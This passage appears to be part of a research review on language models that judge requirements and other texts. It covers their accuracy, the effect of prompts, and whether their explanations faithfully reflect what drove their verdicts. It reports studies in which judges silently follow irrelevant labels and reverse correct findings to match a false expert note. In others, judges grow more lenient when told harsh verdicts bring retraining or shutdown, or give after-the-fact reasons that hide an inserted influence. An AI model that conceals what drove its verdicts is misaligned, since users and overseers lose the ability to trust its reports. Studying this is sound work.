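| Correct | 9 | 11% | 0% |
| Unambiguous | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| Appropriate | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| Complete | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| Singular | 2 | 50% | 18% |
| Necessary | 1 | 0% | 17% |

The researchers conclude that the model almost always misses problems with correctness and necessity. The evidence for correctness is fairly good, since the model typically found one of nine such flaws. The evidence for necessity is very thin, because the experts had found only one unnecessary requirement. The model missed it 100 times, which is a reliable result for that requirement but weak evidence about others. Repeating a run many times reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers but doesn't add requirements to the sample.

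The same results show that a model's verdicts can be much more accurate than its explanations, so a user who checks only the verdicts can overestimate the model. The experts had found flaws in all thirteen requirements, and in a typical run Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 12 of them, which makes 92% of its verdicts correct. But its median precision was 0.48, which means that slightly more than half of the specific flaws it reported were not among those the experts had found.

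Even a precision of 0.48 may overstate how often the explanations are correct. The researchers counted a hit whenever the model and the experts marked the same characteristic for the same requirement. They stored the model's explanations but didn't score them, so if the model correctly called a requirement ambiguous but blamed the wrong word, that still counted as a hit. On the other hand, the figure may be too low if the model reported real flaws that the three experts had overlooked.

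### Too many flaws in 2024, too few in 2026

Opus 4.7 seems to under-report flaws in the NASA items, the opposite of Llama 2's over-reporting in the stopwatch study. Llama 2 reported flaws in 56% of the stopwatch items and 60% of the smart home items, far more than the engineers did. Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about a fifth of the NASA items, compared with a third for the experts. Its agreement with the experts is a kappa of roughly 0.2, between the two kappas for Llama 2.

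Llama 2 is nearly three years older than Opus 4.7, but this is probably not the main reason. The experts at one of the DeepQuali companies had the impression that GPT-4o searched for problems where there were none. In the benchmark, the same model found none of the experts' 30 flaws, and its other figures match those of a judge that marks all thirteen requirements "no issues". (Its false-flag rate is still 15% because the researchers counted a mistaken "no issues" as a false flag.) The requirements were different, but it is hard to believe that this alone explains why GPT-4o seemed too critical in one case and seemed to approve everything in the other.

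The prompts seem a better explanation. The prompts used by Lubos and colleagues and in DeepQuali always included a request for improvements or problems, and covered only one requirement or story at a time. In the benchmark, the model had to check thirteen requirements against seven characteristics in a single answer and comment only where it saw a flaw. Anything it did not consider counted as a pass. The instruction to be "critical and thorough" evidently didn't make up for this.

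The human judgements also differed. The smart home raters judged all 63 requirements correct, whereas the NASA evaluators found 9 of 13 incorrect. The more requirements the humans judge incorrect, the more flaws a model can miss and the fewer false alarms it can raise. To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the human judgements, researchers would need to give one model the same requirements under both kinds of prompt and score it against the same experts.

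### Checking a specification against requirements

Some evidence on prompts comes from a related task with objective answers. Reinpold, Schieseck and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring LLMs for Verifying Technical System Specifications Against Requirements*, gave models a system description and a list of requirements, and asked which requirements the system failed to fulfil. Theirs is the only study of system specifications in the review by He and colleagues.

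The systems were invented workflows for a smart grid, in which households plan their energy use and a grid operator checks the plans. One requirement was that the workflow contain an action called "Set Optimization Horizon". The researchers also built each workflow as a formal model and wrote each requirement as a logical rule, so a program could determine which requirements the workflow met. They compared the program's answers with those of four language models in 1,944 runs.

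Some requirements did not apply. For example, a rule that every battery needs its own smart meter is irrelevant to a household without a battery. If a judge reported that such a household violated this rule, the report would be false and might lead someone to buy an unnecessary meter.

The best models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. The abstract reports F1 scores of 79% to 94% for finding unfulfilled requirements, but this range excludes their results with the basic prompt, which were only 76% and 60%.

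| Prompt | GPT-4o: precision / recall | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.68 |
| Detailed instructions for the evaluation | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.92 / 0.88 |
| One worked example | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.89 |

Nearly half of the violations that Claude reported with the basic instruction did not exist, compared with fewer than one in ten with better instructions. The model and the workflows were the same, so the prompt alone can greatly change how often a judge invents flaws. When the number of requirements in the prompt rose from five to twenty, GPT-4o's recall fell from 0.91 to 0.82 and its precision from 0.93 to 0.79. This supports the idea that the long prompt in the September benchmark made models miss flaws, but it doesn't explain why they raised relatively few false alarms.

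The question of whether a workflow contains a named action has a definite answer, and that answer is in the text. These scores show roughly what models of that generation could do under those two conditions, so they don't carry over directly to judging quality.

### Agreement on user stories

Writing down how to apply quality criteria can make them more definite. Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, did this for 153 user stories that experts, students and GPT-3.5 wrote about a summer camp management system. Three of the researchers scored each story from 1 (not acceptable) to 3 (good) on five criteria, such as whether the language is clear and whether the story gives a reason for the feature. They then turned their rules into a codebook with examples. Ten models scored the same stories with the full codebook, a shortened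 one or none.

Claude 3 Opus agreed most closely with the researchers. Its kappa was 0.81 without the codebook, 0.83 with the short version and 0.87 with the full one. Several other models also exceeded 0.8. GPT-4 did better with the short codebook (0.85) than with the full one (0.78).

This is far better than any result in the studies of "shall" requirements, partly because the test was easier. The researchers counted a disagreement only if one side found a story unacceptable and the other did not, so a 2 against a 3 did not count. They also tested the models on the same stories they had scored while writing the codebook. None of the five criteria requires the judge to know what the client wants, as "correct" and "necessary" do.

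Still, the codebook shows how to turn a vague criterion into one that a reader can check. A story gets the top score for its rationale only if it states the reason explicitly, for instance in a clause beginning "so that". A story in which an administrator wants to create and modify camp rules gets the lowest score because it gives no reason. If a judge explains a low score by saying that the story gives no reason, a reader can check this against the text. But Quattrocchi and colleagues tested only the scores, so the judges may have reached some of them with incorrect explanations.

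### Comparing the judge's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, score a judge's reasons for preferring one chatbot answer to another, using a measure they call rationale consistency. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, human experts had chosen the better one and written down why. GPT-5 split their comments into separate points, dropping duplicates and general remarks such as that an answer was simply better. The judge under test also chose an answer and listed a fixed number of reasons, for example five. Another language model then matched these reasons to the experts' points.

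Let $R_h$ be the experts' points for one example and $s_{ij}$ the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the judge's reason $j$ matches point $i$. Each reason can count for only one point, so that a judge can't score well with a single broad remark. The score for the example is the total of the best possible set of matches $\pi$, divided by the number of points:

$$\frac{1}{|R_h|}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

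Rationale consistency is the average of this score over all examples.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for something called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred the second answer. They noted that the first left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, also chose the second answer. o3-mini's reasons included the answer's layout and its label "Under 100 Characters", but matched none of the experts' four points. o3's reasons matched three. Its explanation correctly put at least two of the first answer's advertisements at 110 to 120 characters; they have 119 and 120.

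Across the whole test, too, the two models chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues tested 19 models. The leading ones were too close in accuracy to tell apart, at around 80%, but their rationale consistency differed clearly, and even the best reached only about 0.4. Changing the model used for the matching step made little difference to the scores.

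Training can widen the gap. When the researchers trained a judge only to choose the right answer, the share of its reasons that cited specific evidence fell from 94% to 45%, and it gave vaguer reasons instead, such as "the code has a logical error". When they gave a judge credit only if its reasons also matched the experts' reasons, it cited specific evidence 99% of the time. A company that trained a judge only on accepted and rejected requirements might therefore get better verdicts but worse explanations.

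The method would be easy to apply to requirements. Suppose experts make four points about the stopwatch requirement on performance: "significant" is vague, there is no figure to test against, the conditions are missing, and the sentence covers both lag and errors. If a judge objects to "significant", the combination of lag and errors, and the word "app", it matches two of the four points and scores 0.5.

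But the score measures agreement with people, which is not quite the same as correctness. o3-mini's remark about the label was true but unimportant, and it added nothing to the score. A real flaw that the experts had overlooked would add nothing either. A made-up flaw, like the objection to "app", only uses up one of the judge's places on the list. For a user who has to act on every reported flaw, the share of the judge's reasons that are sound matters at least as much as the score, and in this example that share is two out of three.

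### When experts disagree

All of these measures except the one for smart grid workflows depend on people judging the text correctly, and people often disagree. In the user story study, pairs of annotators agreed with kappas between 0.52 and 0.85, depending on the criterion, before they settled their differences. Agreement was lowest on whether a story describes a problem without implying a solution, and most of the models also agreed least with the final labels on that criterion. Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 pieces of creative writing and discarded every example on which they disagreed, which left 207.

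Quattrocchi and colleagues point out that some models agreed with the human labels more closely than the annotators had agreed with each other. The comparison gives the models an advantage, because the annotators worked before the codebook existed, while the models had the codebook and were scored against the labels that came out of the discussion.

Agreement among people doesn't guarantee correctness either. Most of the stopwatch raters judged it correct that users should enter split times by hand but incorrect that they should enter lap times by hand, although the two requirements are otherwise identical and the client had asked for both kinds of time.

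For some characteristics, a good explanation can show that the flaw exists without a vote among experts. A judge that labels a requirement ambiguous can give two readings of it. If competent engineers could act on either reading, the requirement is ambiguous, no matter how many experts passed it. Similarly, a judge can show that a requirement is not singular by listing its separate demands.

A judgement that a requirement is not "necessary" is harder to check. A requirement is unnecessary if no need and no higher-level requirement calls for it. One counterexample refutes the judgement, but nobody can confirm it without knowing all the needs. Suppose a specification requires a stopwatch app to show the phase of the moon. The explanation "Nothing in the project description calls for this" is correct if the description contains no such need. "Users do not need this" may still be false, for example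 if the client plans to sell the app to people who fish at night. The user can check the first explanation in a minute because it is only about text the judge was given.

The same applies to "correct", because the project documents may not record everything the client had in mind. Experts who know the domain may well judge requirements against that too, which could be one reason Opus 4.7 found so few of the incorrect requirements in the NASA set. If so, it missed some of them because it lacked information rather than because it read the documents poorly, and a better model with the same documents would miss them too.

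## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

An explanation can be convincing and true of the requirement yet have played no part in the verdict. Suppose a judge rejects every requirement labelled "draft" and passes every requirement labelled "approved". Given the requirement "The app shall respond quickly", labelled "draft", it returns the verdict "not verifiable" with the explanation that "quickly" sets no measurable limit. The explanation is true, and most engineers would accept it, but the label decided the verdict. If somebody changes the label to "approved", the judge will pass the same sentence.

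An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its verdict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* uses this definition and recommends treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a strict yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic. An explanation can be plausible to the reader and correct about the requirement without being faithful.

The wording of an explanation can't show whether it is faithful. A judge that really reacts to the word "quickly" would give the same explanation as the judge that reacts to the label. Asking the judge whether the label influenced it doesn't help much either, because a language model has no separate information about how it reached its verdict (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., *From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The simplest way to tell the two judges apart is to change the label, leave the sentence alone and see whether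 the verdict changes.

### How a cue test works

A cue is a piece of information that should not affect the verdict. For a judge that compares two answers to the same question, researchers test the effect of a cue as follows:

1. They choose pairs of answers and keep the wording fixed throughout.
2. They label one answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, and ask the judge which is better and why.
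3. They swap the labels and ask again.
4. They count the pairs for which the judge's choice changed.
5. They count the explanations that mention the label.

The two prompts differ only in their labels, so if the choice changes, either the labels or chance changed it. In that case, an explanation that cites only the clarity or accuracy of the answers leaves out something that affected the verdict.

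In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six models. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5, a Reddit dataset, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The invented labels gave each text a date (1950 or 2025), a source (a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown), or an author who was old or young, male or female, black or white, educated or uneducated. The prompt asked for the number of the better text and then a brief reason, so each model gave its verdict before explaining it.

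The paper defines its measure of changed verdicts in two ways. Let $n_+$ be the number of pairs in which the judge chose whichever text was labelled 2025, $n_-$ the number in which it chose whichever was labelled 1950, and $N$ the number of all pairs. In the remaining pairs the judge chose the same text both times. The methods section describes the share of choices that changed, but the table captions describe the net shift towards one label:

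$$\text{share changed} = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{N} \qquad \text{net shift} = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{N}$$

The tables must show the net shift, because they contain negative values and a share cannot be negative. Changes in opposite directions cancel out, so a net shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of the 100 choices changed, and a net shift of zero shows only that the judge had no consistent preference.

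### Labels that changed verdicts without appearing in the explanations

On the factual questions, the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points and Llama 3's by 37 points towards the answer labelled 2025. None of their explanations mentioned the dates. On the stories, the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, which means it preferred whichever story had the newer label in at least 71 of 100 pairs. It gave other reasons for each choice and never mentioned the dates.

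The table gives the results for the story pairs. The number before each slash is the net shift in points towards the newer, human or educated label, and the number after it is the percentage of explanations that mention the label.

| Judge | Date | Source: human or language model | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 / 1 | 7 / 0 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 / 0 | 45 / 1.5 | 35 / 6.5 |
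| Qwen3 235B | 29 / 5 | 25 / 0 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

Chance could account for the smallest of these shifts. If 20 of 100 choices changed at random, the net shift would usually be within four or five points of zero and would practically never reach 30.

The models also favoured texts by supposedly old authors, and their explanations almost never mentioned age. Gender and ethnicity produced only small shifts in no consistent direction. Among the source labels, "expert" had the strongest effect on GPT-4o. On the factual questions, it shifted choices by 18 points compared with an unknown source, while "human" shifted them by 7.

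On the factual questions, Gemma's explanations mentioned the date labels in 46% of cases and Qwen's in 57%, and their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The explanations that mentioned the dates are arguably more faithful than GPT-4o's, because the dates probably did affect the verdict. The date may even be a good reason, since an answer about science from 1950 could well be out of date. It is a much worse reason for preferring a story, but on the stories the same two models' choices shifted almost as far, and their explanations mentioned the dates in 0% and 5% of cases.

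Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict either. On the factual questions, Gemma referred to the author's ethnicity in 25% of its explanations and Qwen in 46%, but the net shifts were 0 and −3 points. The mention rates cover all explanations, including those for choices that didn't change, so they can't show whether the explanations that mention a label are for the verdicts it influenced. A mention rate of zero doesn't have this problem, because a label that appears in no explanation is also missing from the explanations for those verdicts.

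An earlier workshop paper, *The Silent Judge* (Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani), reported the same pattern for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with source and date labels. It comes from the same group and uses the same two datasets, so it adds little independent support. All the models in both papers are now old; GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku date from the first half of 2024.

### Tests on newer models

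Current judges seem to react less to some labels. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran twelve bias tests on seven language models, including five from 2026 such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They also sent each original prompt twice, so that they could subtract the changes that happen without any cue:

$$\text{excess} = \text{share changed by the cue} - \text{share changed by repetition}$$

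The study counted a bias only if the excess was clearly above 5 verdicts in 100. By this standard, none of the five 2026 models favoured an answer because a famous model had supposedly written it or because most people supposedly preferred it. The prompt had told them to ignore the names of the assistants, which may have helped. It had also told them to ignore length, yet all five were biased when the better answer contained padding. Averaged over the tests, their excess ranged from 8.6 to 11.3 verdicts in 100, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o, so newer judges are not less biased overall. The study measured only verdicts, so it shows that irrelevant features still influence them, but not whether the explanations mention those features.

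A claim about the quality of work seems to influence a judge more than a label that only names a source. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that can run code and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. They ran each case three times with the note and three times without it, and compared the majority verdicts. Depending on the judge and the type of task, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been right. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%. In a separate experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a source but gave no opinion had about as much effect as filler text of the same length.

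Brown and colleagues had other models compare the judges' work with and without the note. In 67% of the harmful changes by Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated as before, reached the right conclusion, and then reversed it to match the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had arrived but still failed the work in deference to the expert. An explanation that openly includes this reversal is faithful and lets a user see that something went wrong. But Brown and colleagues did not report how many explanations mentioned the note.

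In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) checked whether a judge model's reasoning mentioned an influence on its verdicts. They asked three open models to judge whether 1,520 responses were safe, and told them what their verdicts would lead to, for instance that low scores would get the assessed model retrained or shut down. On average, the share of responses judged unsafe fell by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest fall the paper highlights, from 33.1% to 23.3%, was in borderline cases judged by a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. A keyword search of that reasoning found no reference to the consequences in 4,560 judgements.

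That zero is suspicious. The search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and at least one of these words should have appeared by chance in thousands of discussions of dangerous chemicals and similar topics. The detailed results for this model also cover only about 3,460 judgements. The search may therefore have missed part of the reasoning. The shift in verdicts doesn't depend on the search, but it is small, and the researchers ran each case only once.

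*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) has some evidence from newer judges. When asked only for a preference, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations over the plain one in 371 of 400 comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 147. When the prompt told Sonnet to put correctness first, it declared all 400 comparisons a tie, yet 31% to 40% of its explanations for ties, depending on the dataset, contained words about citations. The paper distinguishes perceiving a cue from using it. A simple count of mentions can therefore make a judge's explanations look more faithful than they are.

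No study of judges as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol seems to have reported both how often an influence changed the verdict and how often the explanation mentioned it. It is therefore unknown whether these judges' explanations leave out influences as often as those of the 2024 models.

### Cues in a specification

No one seems to have published a cue test on requirements or specifications. He et al. noted the lack of thorough research on bias in language models that judge software engineering work. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of such models, still describes the findings on code as often limited to a single type of bias or a single task. The studies of requirements could not have detected an effect of labels. For example, the prompt that Lubos et al. used (reproduced in Baltes et al.) has no slot for an author, a date or an approval status.

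Real specifications often contain all of these. Whether such information is irrelevant depends on what the judge is assessing. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the same edit can leave the correct verdict unchanged under one criterion and reverse it under another.

The author's name should not affect the verdict, because none of the nine characteristics depends on who wrote the requirement. The closest tests of this use other technical texts. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) examines how language models that judge code react to comments that suggest an expert author, declare the code correct or say "I'm new to coding". *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites several studies in which language models acting as peer reviewers favoured prominent authors and elite institutions. A company that sends a supplier's requirements to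 a language model for judgement might want to remove the supplier's name first.

**Approval status.** "Approved by the chief engineer" resembles the expert's note in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. It is some evidence that the requirement is good, so a judge that uses it isn't simply making a mistake. But the user wants a second opinion, not a repeat of the chief engineer's. Scores from an earlier review could have a similar effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores in the prompt influence new ones, and that neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced this influence in the one case where they were tested.

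A requirement's age doesn't make it ambiguous, though an old requirement may be obsolete, which bears on whether it is "necessary" and "correct". In the closest experiment, which used real technical standards, Shah, Kakade and Patel (*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, 2026) asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a later one had replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In 24 cases, the researchers added a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old standard as "in force".

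| Judge | Replaced standards caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the wrong status line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

This isn't a strict cue test, because status is relevant to the question. The judges were also checking whether documents were current, not whether they were well written. Still, most of the missed answers passed without comment, although the judges had enough evidence to doubt the status line. A specification with an out-of-date status field could have the same effect.

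**Template wording** should affect one verdict and leave most others alone. A requirement in the approved "shall" form should do better on "conforming", but it is no more necessary than the same demand in casual English. Judges may not keep these verdicts separate. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated search across seven models and three decision tasks to find features that influence a model's decisions but never appear in its reasoning. One of the features it found was the formality of the writing.

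The length of a requirement is worth testing because Lukassen and colleagues found a bias against padding in all five newer models. A longer requirement may be more complete or less singular, so a test would have to add words that change neither its completeness nor its singularity.

A cue test on requirements would take little work. Judging the ten stopwatch requirements on nine characteristics gives 90 verdicts per round. Researchers could run one round with the label "approved" and one with "draft", then repeat the "approved" round to measure how often verdicts change by chance. If 14 verdicts changed with the label and 5 changed on repetition, the excess would be 9 in 90, or 10%. They could then count how many of the explanations for the 14 changed verdicts mention the label. Ten requirements are too few for a firm result, but the 63 smart home requirements would give 567 verdicts per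 round.

### Objections to the test

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. No short text can list everything that influenced a large model, but the reasons it does list may still have contributed to the verdict. People's explanations are incomplete too. An engineer who rejects a requirement because "significant" is vague may also have read it more harshly because a rival team wrote it, but the vagueness still contributed to the rejection.

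To see whether explanations merely lacked room for the cue, Zaman and Srivastava gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer and had them reason before answering. They generated many explanations per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations mentions the hint. If $n$ explanations led to the hinted answer and $c$ of them mention the hint, this chance is

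$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the two others. This suggests that the models can mention such a hint but often don't. However, a user usually reads only one explanation. If all questions were alike, a 90% chance with 16 explanations would mean only about a 13% chance with one. Generating more explanations made hardly any difference when the hint was in the metadata, as a requirement's author or status would be.

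The objection is correct that an omission doesn't make the stated reasons false. But the text is identical in both versions of the prompt, so reasons that refer only to the text can't explain why the verdicts differ. If a judge passes a requirement labelled "approved" and rejects the same requirement labelled "draft", "the sentence is vague" is at best part of the cause, and the user would most want to know the part that was left out.

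The answer format can also keep a judge from mentioning something that influenced its verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a brief reason, which leaves little room for doubts about a label. Shah and colleagues gave the judges an extra option for reporting that the record conflicted with the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it in 14 of the 24 cases. The other judges rarely or never did, so the format was probably not the main reason they didn't report the conflict.

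Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests which alter a model's input are unsuitable for explanations that the model writes about itself, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Models may also react to trivial changes unrelated to the reasons under test, such as a missing comma. And if researchers delete the words that an explanation cites, the model may refuse to answer or fall back on what it learned in training.

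Researchers can largely separate chance from bias by repeating each prompt. When Lukassen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 each prompt twice, it changed about 9% of its verdicts on one dataset and under 1% on the other. Without the repetition, they could easily have mistaken the 9% for bias. Marioriyad and colleagues did not repeat their prompts, but random changes have no direction, so they can't explain net shifts of 30 or 71 points.

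The problems with altered text mostly affect tests that delete words. A cue test leaves the assessed text intact, and swapping two labels preserves the prompt's length and layout. Sensitivity to commas would push choices in both directions rather than consistently towards "2025". Researchers who add a note instead of swapping labels need a control. Lukassen and colleagues used a neutral note saying that one of the assistants was a software engineer.

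Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer researchers to ask whether explanations help people act well, but they don't regard this as a substitute for faithfulness and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." That claim is a little too strong for requirements. If a judge's explanation is that "quickly" has no measurable limit, the engineer can fix the sentence whatever caused the verdict. Faithfulness matters more when the engineer has to decide whether to trust the next verdict, or when the judge passes a requirement and there is nothing to fix.

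Some researchers look for the influence inside the model instead. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) found that biased inputs shift a judge's internal activity in characteristic directions. A measure based on these directions predicted the judge's failures on three new benchmarks with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

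Passing a cue test doesn't prove much by itself. A judge that finds every requirement "not singular" passes, because no label can change its verdict. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both how often a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter and how often it changes after one that should. They asked seven judges whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. At settings where the verdicts stayed the same after about 95% of the irrelevant edits, they changed after only 32% of the relevant ones, such as turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a claim about all basins. For a requirement, the corresponding check is to repair the flaw that the explanation names and see whether the judge then passes the sentence. Faithfulness therefore depends partly on whether a reader can use the explanation to predict the new verdict.

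## Explanations written before the verdict

In the label tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, each judge chose a text before giving its reasons. A language model writes one word after another, so its explanation can influence its verdict only if the explanation comes first.

### What the order changes

Write $x$ for the prompt, $v$ for the verdict and $e$ for the explanation. The probability of a complete answer is then

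$$\text{verdict first: } P(v \mid x)\,P(e \mid x, v) \qquad \text{explanation first: } P(e \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, e)$$

When the judge writes the verdict $v$ first, the explanation $e$ does not affect it. Given "The app shall respond quickly", the judge writes "not verifiable" and then adds text that fits that verdict. If it had written "verifiable", it would probably have defended that instead, much as GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible reasons for whichever verdict Unterbusch and Vogelsang supplied.

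Such an explanation can still be faithful, because the word "quickly" may have led to both the verdict and the explanation. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) makes the same point about what it calls post-hoc reasoning. But the procedure doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the reason for the verdict. Lubos and colleagues asked Llama 2 for "yes" or "no" and then added "Explain your decision", so it most likely gave its verdicts on the stopwatch requirements before explaining them.

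A model can give a different score if it writes its reasons before the score instead of after it. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, had four GPT models rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). They kept the task the same and swapped the order of the score and the reasons in the output. One version of GPT-4 averaged 5.34 with the reasons first and 3.26 with the score first, although its reasons were similar. It averaged 3.13 when it gave no reasons.

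A later version of GPT-4 was an exception. It averaged 7.54 with the reasons first, 7.69 with the score first and 6.74 with no reasons. Reasons written after the score can't have affected it, so the request for reasons in the prompt probably raised the average from 6.74 to 7.69. The researchers didn't compare any of these scores with human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show which order produces more accurate scores.

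Other studies suggest that reasoning first does improve verdicts. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested a small model, Qwen3 4B, as a judge with and without reasoning. When they padded the worse of two answers, its verdicts were 83% consistent when it reasoned and 74% when it did not. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own code over better code in 65% of cases when it answered directly and in 21% when it reasoned first. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several remedies for bias, and on one benchmark step-by-step reasoning was the best single remedy for three of the five judges.

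These results are about verdicts, though. Reasoning first can improve a judge's verdicts even if its explanation leaves out something that influenced them.

### Why going first is not enough

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues had models reason step by step before answering and planted hints at a particular answer in the prompt. The hints shifted the answers, but the reasoning did not mention them, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length, which also rarely mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. In a replication by Zaman and Srivastava with three small models, at least 80% of the explanations for changed answers left out the hint, whatever the task and type of hint.

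Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that a hint can change a model's reasoning, and through it the answer, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. For example, the label "draft" might prompt a judge to write down more objections, which would then lead it to reject the specification.

In other cases the written reasoning has no effect on the answer. Researchers can test for this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking the model for its answer at that point, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does. If the answer stays the same from the first sentence on, the rest of the reasoning did not produce it.

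A model can also favour one answer without any hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One question was whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs, and in one of them it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 runs. This time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but reading both shows that they are inconsistent.

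By the researchers' strict criteria, such contradictions occurred in 13% of the pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning. They found signs of the bias inside a model before its reasoning began, though they acknowledge that a question's wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls. Claude's low rate is encouraging, but these questions have definite answers. Whether a requirement is clear enough is more debatable, so a model biased towards one verdict can more easily produce an argument for it.

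The same check would work on requirements. Researchers could ask a judge whether a requirement is singular and, separately, whether it combines several demands. If the judge answers "no" to both, its answers contradict each other, and at least one of its explanations must be wrong.

*Trust, but Don't Verify*, a 2026 study of how models assess sources, suggests that reasoning is unlikely to remove an existing weakness. Four models treated sources with impossible statistics almost the same as sources with valid ones, with or without reasoning. Reasoning can also introduce errors. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 began by assessing answers independently, then gradually revised its assessment to agree with a false statement about what most people thought.

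A judge that reasons in writing makes its decision somewhere within the explanation. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that its judges had already committed to a decision in their prose before they reached the verdict field, which only copied it. Any reasons given after that commitment are post-hoc, even though they precede the verdict.

Many current models also write out long reasoning, which the user may not see, before their visible answer. Even when the visible explanation comes before the verdict, the model may have already reached that verdict in the hidden reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55% of these cases, the hidden reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 12%, neither mentioned it.

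### Asking for the reasons afterwards

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, which for the scientists was Einstein. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's hidden reasoning, worded as its own thought, that gave a reason to leave Einstein out. The reason was either absurd (hatred of humans) or mild (pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name). They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

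| Model | Lists that still had the item: absurd / mild reason | Later answers that gave the inserted reason: absurd / mild |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26% / 44% | 5% / 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% / 7% | 18% / 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8% / 14% | 1% / 14% |

Without the inserted sentence, over 99% of the lists contained the expected item. Written reasoning can therefore strongly affect what follows it, which is the main argument for putting the explanation first. But when asked afterwards, the models mostly gave other reasons, such as wanting to include a range of fields.

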